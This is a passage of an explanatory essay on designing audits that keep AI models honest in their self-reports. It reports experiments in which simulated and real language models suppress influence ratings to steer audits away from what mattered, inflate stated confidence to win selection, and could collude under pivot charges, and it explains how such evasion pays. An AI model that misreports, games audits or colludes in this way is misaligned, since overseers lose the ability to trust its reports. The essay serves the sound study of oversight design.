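A real overseer would probably check something if a model said that nothing had influenced its answer, but the model could still keep audits away from the factors that mattered. If the input also contains a factor with no influence, the model can rate that factor at 0.01 and all the others at zero. Every audit then goes to that factor, and the model's penalty is only 0.0001.

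Bańka and Chudziak suggest that the trader in their experiment could respond to temptation similarly, by narrowing its typed claims so that an audit has fewer inconsistencies to find.

### How much of the budget should ignore the report?

The overseer can compromise by using a share α of his budget to audit randomly chosen factors and allocating the rest according to the ratings. This share, which doesn't depend on the report, is called an *audit floor*. In the example, the model's expected payoff is −0.083 if it reports honestly, whatever α is, and −0.333α if it reports all zeros. Honesty is therefore better for the model only if α is more than 0.25.

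The necessary floor depends on how noisy the audits are. If every factor has the same influence Δ, the condition in Zhang and colleagues' proof simplifies to

α > (1 − Δ) / (1 − Δ + nΔ)

With three replacements per audit, the floor must exceed about 4% if Δ is 0.9 and 75% if Δ is 0.1. Weak influences are the hardest to get an agent to report, because hiding them adds little error while reporting them exposes the agent to noisy audits. More replacements per audit lower the floor. With ten, it falls from 25% to about 9% in the two-factor example.

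Zhang and colleagues found that a floor of 10% was enough to make honesty beat the all-zero report in almost all of their test cases, probably because their factors were seldom as ambiguous as those in the example. In the four cases they print in full, every factor either always changed the answer or never did. Such factors produce no sampling noise, so any floor is enough.

A floor that deters a model from reporting all zeros may not deter it from leaving out a single factor. For example, with influences of 0.9 and 0.5 and a floor of 10%, an honest report has an expected score of −0.050 and the all-zero report −0.059, but a report that rates the first factor at 0.9 and leaves out the second, noisier one gets −0.045. Deterring that omission would take a floor above 13%. The paper's theorem compares honesty only with the all-zero report, although honest reports also beat the partial distortions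 tested in simulations with floors of 10% or more. An overseer who doesn't know how noisy his audits are would be safer with a larger floor. If he audits entirely at random, an honest report has the best expected score whatever the influences are.

### What simulated and real models did

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues computed the best report for a simulated optimiser in 4,000 cases, drawn from five commercial language models and four sets of questions. When audits followed the ratings, the optimiser lowered its ratings of 36.9% of factors to zero and rated the rest truthfully. Every rating was truthful under random audits, and about 98% were truthful with a 10% floor.

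The figure of 63.1% makes the optimiser look better than it was. When the researchers added a bonus for each reported factor that an audit covered, the optimiser inflated exactly 63.1% of factors, and in theory the bonus should lead it to inflate factors with no influence. This suggests that without the bonus it had rated every factor at zero, and was right only about those that didn't matter. Some of the suppressed factors may also have changed the answer every time. Rating these honestly would have carried no penalty, so the optimiser had nothing to gain by hiding them.

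Real models followed the incentive mainly when they were shown the payoffs. The researchers described the audit rule to the five models, offered them a menu of reports and asked for the one with the highest expected reward. When the menu showed each report's payoff, the models nearly always chose suppression if audits followed the ratings and truth if audits were random. When they had to work out the payoffs from the description, they chose truth much less often.

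The nearly perfect switching is weak evidence of strategic behaviour, because the prompt told the models to pick the highest reward shown. In games with repeated feedback, though, models suppressed more when audits followed the ratings, and the difference was clearer for the two strongest models over 20 rounds. Current models may rarely discover on their own that staying silent benefits them, but the audit rule would still matter if developers trained models on these scores.

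### When stated confidence wins selection

An agent that explains its answer gains nothing by claiming a large influence. But in a team of agents, a coordinator may use each agent's stated confidence to decide whose work to pursue, so an agent can gain by claiming high confidence. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models exaggerate under these conditions.

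Six agents, drawn from three models, each proposed material in response to a web-search query and reported how likely the material was to be relevant. The researchers then kept the proposals fixed and asked for the reports again under different payoffs. The two agents that reported the highest likelihoods would be selected. Across 200 queries, the models' reports changed as follows.

| Payoff described to the agents | Average rise in confidence | Agents below the cutoff who moved above it |
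|---|---|---|
| None (a neutral repeat of the question) | 0 | 0% |
| A benefit from selection | 0.218 | 95.8% |
| The same benefit plus a Brier score | 0.070 | 51.6% |

The rises are relative to the neutral repeat. Scoring the forecasts cut the inflation by about two-thirds, but half the agents below the cutoff still claimed enough to be selected.

The formula for the cost of an audit also explains why a proper scoring rule isn't enough here. Its first term is the square of the misstatement, so overstating by d costs the agent ηd² on average, where η is the weight on the score. (In the earlier web-page forecast, overstating by 0.2 cost 0.04.) If the overstatement carries the agent over the cutoff, it also gains the whole benefit of selection, b. Exaggeration pays whenever

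b > ηd²

With b = 1, deterring an exaggeration of 0.1 takes a weight η of at least 100, and deterring one of 0.01 takes at least 10,000. However large the weight, an agent close enough to the cutoff gains by exaggerating, because it gets the full benefit on reaching the cutoff and the penalty for a small exaggeration is tiny. In the web-search experiments, both b and η were 1, so every exaggeration that won selection left the agent better off. The models that stayed below the cutoff were more honest than the payoffs required.

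### A payment that removes the reason to exaggerate

Zhou and colleagues propose a payment rule called *audited pivot scoring*. Suppose the coordinator has one place to fill. Filling it is worth 1 to the coordinator if the chosen material turns out to be relevant, and being selected is worth 1 to the agent. Agent A believes its material has a 0.6 chance of being relevant, and its rival B reports 0.7. The table shows A's expected payoff from telling the truth and from reporting 0.8, with η = 1.

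| Part of A's payoff | A says 0.6 and B wins | A says 0.8 and A wins |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of selection | 0 | 1.00 |
| Repayment of that benefit | 0 | −1.00 |
| Charge for displacing B | 0 | −0.70 |
| Credit for the actual outcome | 0 | 0.60 |
| Brier score | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Total | 0.76 | 0.62 |

The repayment removes A's incentive to seek the place for its own sake. The charge for displacing B, which economists call a *pivot charge*, equals the value the other agents would have provided without A, minus the value they provide now. The outcome credit pays A the value of the place if its material proves relevant. Together, the charge and the credit align A's incentives with the coordinator's interests, so A has reason to seek the place only if it believes its material is better than B's. The Brier score gives A a reason to report exactly 0.6, because that report has the highest average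 score. The charge and the credit alone would not, because B would win whenever A reported any figure below 0.7.

Only the last two parts require the coordinator to learn whether the material was relevant. He audits each proposal with a fixed probability ε, including the proposals he did not select, and divides the audited payments by ε. At an audit rate of 10%, an agent has a one-in-ten chance of receiving ten times the ordinary outcome credit and score, so its average payment is the same as under a full audit. The audit rate does not depend on anything the agents say, so they cannot avoid an audit by changing their reports.

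A simpler rule, which Zhou and colleagues credit to Boutilier, keeps only the repayment and the Brier score. It also makes honest reporting the agent's best choice. In the table, A would get 0.76 by telling the truth and 0.72 by exaggerating. The full rule widens this gap from 0.04 to 0.14, which could matter for an agent that miscalculates its payoffs.

The researchers tested both rules on real models by giving each agent a tool that listed the expected payoff of every possible report. The agent still chose its own report.

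| Payment rule, with payoffs shown | Average distance from original belief | Agents who crossed the cutoff | Same agents selected, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection benefit and Brier score | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Repayment and Brier score | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited pivot scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Both rules removed nearly all the distortion. But the tool calculated the payoffs from the agent's original belief, so an agent could recover that belief by finding the largest payoff in the list. Like the menu experiment, this shows that models act on payoffs they can see, but not whether they would recognise the value of honesty from a description of the rule. Under the Brier score alone, showing the payoffs led more agents to cross the cutoff than in the experiment without the tool.

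For these models, the simpler rule reproduced the correct selection more often. The best evidence for the full rule comes from simulations in which optimisers made small random errors in calculating their payoffs. These errors changed the selection in 11.2% of cases under the full rule and 18.6% under the simpler one.

### Risk, hidden gains and collusion

Dividing payments by the audit rate preserves their average but makes them much more variable. Zhou and colleagues found that the variance of payments at a 10% audit rate was 15.4 times its full-audit level in the web-search task and 30.1 times in a task on diagnosing database faults. In more than half of the rounds, the coordinator audited nobody. The proof that honesty is best assumes that agents care only about their average payoff in the current round. An agent that disliked risk might prefer a slightly false report with steadier payments,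 and a model in training would receive a much noisier signal about which reports are better.

The repayment also has to match the value of selection to the agent. Suppose the coordinator underestimates this value by 0.05 in the one-place example. Under the simpler rule, any agent whose belief is less than √0.05 (about 0.22) below the cutoff then gains by exaggerating. Under the full rule, an agent whose belief is g below its rival's report also loses g by displacing that rival, so it gains only if g + g² is less than 0.05, or g is less than about 0.048.

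In the web-search simulation, a 5% error in the estimated benefit reduced the share of queries with exactly the right selection from 100% to 46.5% under the full rule and to about 15% under the simpler one. Errors of that size seem hard to avoid when the benefit is as vague as influence over a later decision.

The pivot charge can make collusion profitable, a problem the proposal does not address. Suppose A believes 0.8, B believes 0.7, and a developer rewards the two agents for their combined payoff. If both are honest, A wins and pays a charge of 0.7. If B instead reports 0.2, A pays 0.5 less and B loses 0.25 from its Brier score, so together they gain 0.25. Under the simpler rule they would gain nothing, because neither agent's final payoff depends on the other's report.

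### When should audits follow the claims?

Different payoffs explain the apparent conflict between the case for report-independent audits and Carroll and Egorov's result, in which an employer learns everything about a candidate by testing each skill in proportion to its claimed share. The candidate's pay rises with the skill the employer believes she has, so claiming no skill would earn her nothing. The model explaining its answer, by contrast, gets no credit for naming an influence. Its score can never exceed zero, and an audit can only lower it.

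The reward for an unaudited claim affects honesty only when the audit rate depends on the report, because otherwise the sender can't change her chance of an audit. That reward then determines whether she tries to attract audits or avoid them. A flat bonus for audited claims can encourage inflated claims, as it did with the simulated optimiser's ratings. The employer in Carroll and Egorov's model avoids this problem because a candidate who claims a skill she lacks gets nothing when he tests it.

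In peer grading, an audit can be attractive to the person being audited. In *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019) consider students who grade one another's work as "good" or "bad". A teaching assistant sometimes grades the same work. A student earns a reward if the two grades match, and nothing if nobody checks their grade.

In one example, 80% of assignments are good, and the assistant and careful students each grade correctly 90% of the time. For a student, the effort of grading carefully offsets 1/25 of the reward. A lazy student who always says "good" matches the assistant 74% of the time, compared with 82% for a careful one. To make that small difference worth the effort, the assistant must check half of the assignments if the checking rate doesn't depend on the student's report.

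The best report-dependent rule checks about 10% of "good" grades and 29% of "bad" ones. A lazy student who always says "good" then expects 0.74 × 0.10, or about 0.075 of the reward. A careful student expects 0.115 minus 0.04 for the effort, which is also 0.075. Always saying "bad" has the same expected value, so neither lazy strategy beats careful work. With three students per assignment, the assistant grades 18% of assignments instead of 50%.

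The saving requires the assistant to sometimes leave the "good" reports on an assignment unchecked and unrewarded, even after grading that assignment to check a "bad" report. Using each grade to check every student who reported on that assignment would restore some of the advantage of always saying "good", and Zarkoob and colleagues prove that it would increase the total amount of checking.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* finds another case in which audits should depend on what the agent reports. In its model, higher reports earn higher payments, and if the audit budget is too small, every agent claims to be the highest type. The best policy is then to spend the whole budget auditing that claim.

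A developer who rewards a coding agent for reporting success therefore has good reason to check reports of success most closely. If he also asks the agent which shortcuts it took, he should audit some of the reports that list none. If he audited only when the agent admitted a shortcut, it could avoid audits by admitting nothing.

### Can agents check one another?

*Peer prediction* tries to reduce the need for audits by paying each agent according to how well its report matches, or helps to predict, the reports of others. If everyone else is honest, an agent usually does best by being honest too. But agents can also agree without doing the work, for example by all grading essays on their formatting.

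Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, found that under fairly general conditions peer prediction does not reduce the number of audits an overseer needs, and may increase it. For example, suppose careful graders agree with one another, and with a trusted grader, 80% of the time. Judging only the formatting takes no effort, and graders who do this always agree with one another but match the trusted grade only 50% of the time. A grader gains 1 from a match and loses 0.1 in effort by grading carefully.

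If the overseer audits a share p of grades against the trusted grader and pays a fixed amount for the rest, careful work is worthwhile when 0.8p − 0.1 is at least 0.5p, so he must audit at least a third of the grades. If he instead pays for agreement with other students on the unaudited grades, he must audit more. Each student expects 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 if everyone works carefully and 0.5p + (1 − p) if everyone grades on formatting, so the students do better by all working carefully only if p is at least 0.6. If all the others grade on formatting, careful work is worthwhile for a single student only if p is at least 0.75.

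Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reply in *Spot Check Equivalence* that this result depends on restrictive assumptions. Gao and colleagues fix the size of the payments, although higher payments would reduce the number of audits needed. They add up payments task by task, but a tournament that ranks agents can motivate them for less money. They also assume that agents who make no effort agree perfectly with each other.

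Xu and colleagues measure a peer-prediction method by the share of tasks an overseer would have to check against the truth to motivate agents equally well. In one simulation, simply rewarding agreement motivated agents as well as checking more than 60% of tasks. But careless agents in that simulation made independent random errors, so they had no easy way to agree, and the model assumed that agents honestly reported what they saw. The reply accepts that signals easier to judge than the truth are a real problem in many settings. People who label AI answers, for instance, can judge whether an answer sounds authoritative more easily than whether it is true.

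The method has some experimental support in language models. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), a small "expert" model estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after seeing a second model's answer. The second model's reward is the logarithm of the later probability divided by the earlier one. If its answer raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.5, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. If its answer leaves the probability unchanged, the reward is zero.

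Earlier training had made a model with 8 billion parameters deceptive. Retraining it with these scores restored most of its lost truthfulness, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters and no special training. Asking a small model to judge answers directly worked much less well, and did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was five to twenty times the judge's size.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher payoff. With a large and varied pool of models, honesty remains approximately optimal even if their beliefs differ. But the proof assumes that each model has a single private answer to report, and Gao and colleagues reject this kind of assumption as unrealistic. Models trained on similar text may share many easy signals, including popular misconceptions,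 and could agree on those instead of reporting honestly. Such shared signals would be especially likely in the training experiment, which used four copies of one model. Audits against the truth avoid this weakness if an agent's payoff depends only on its own report and what the audit finds.
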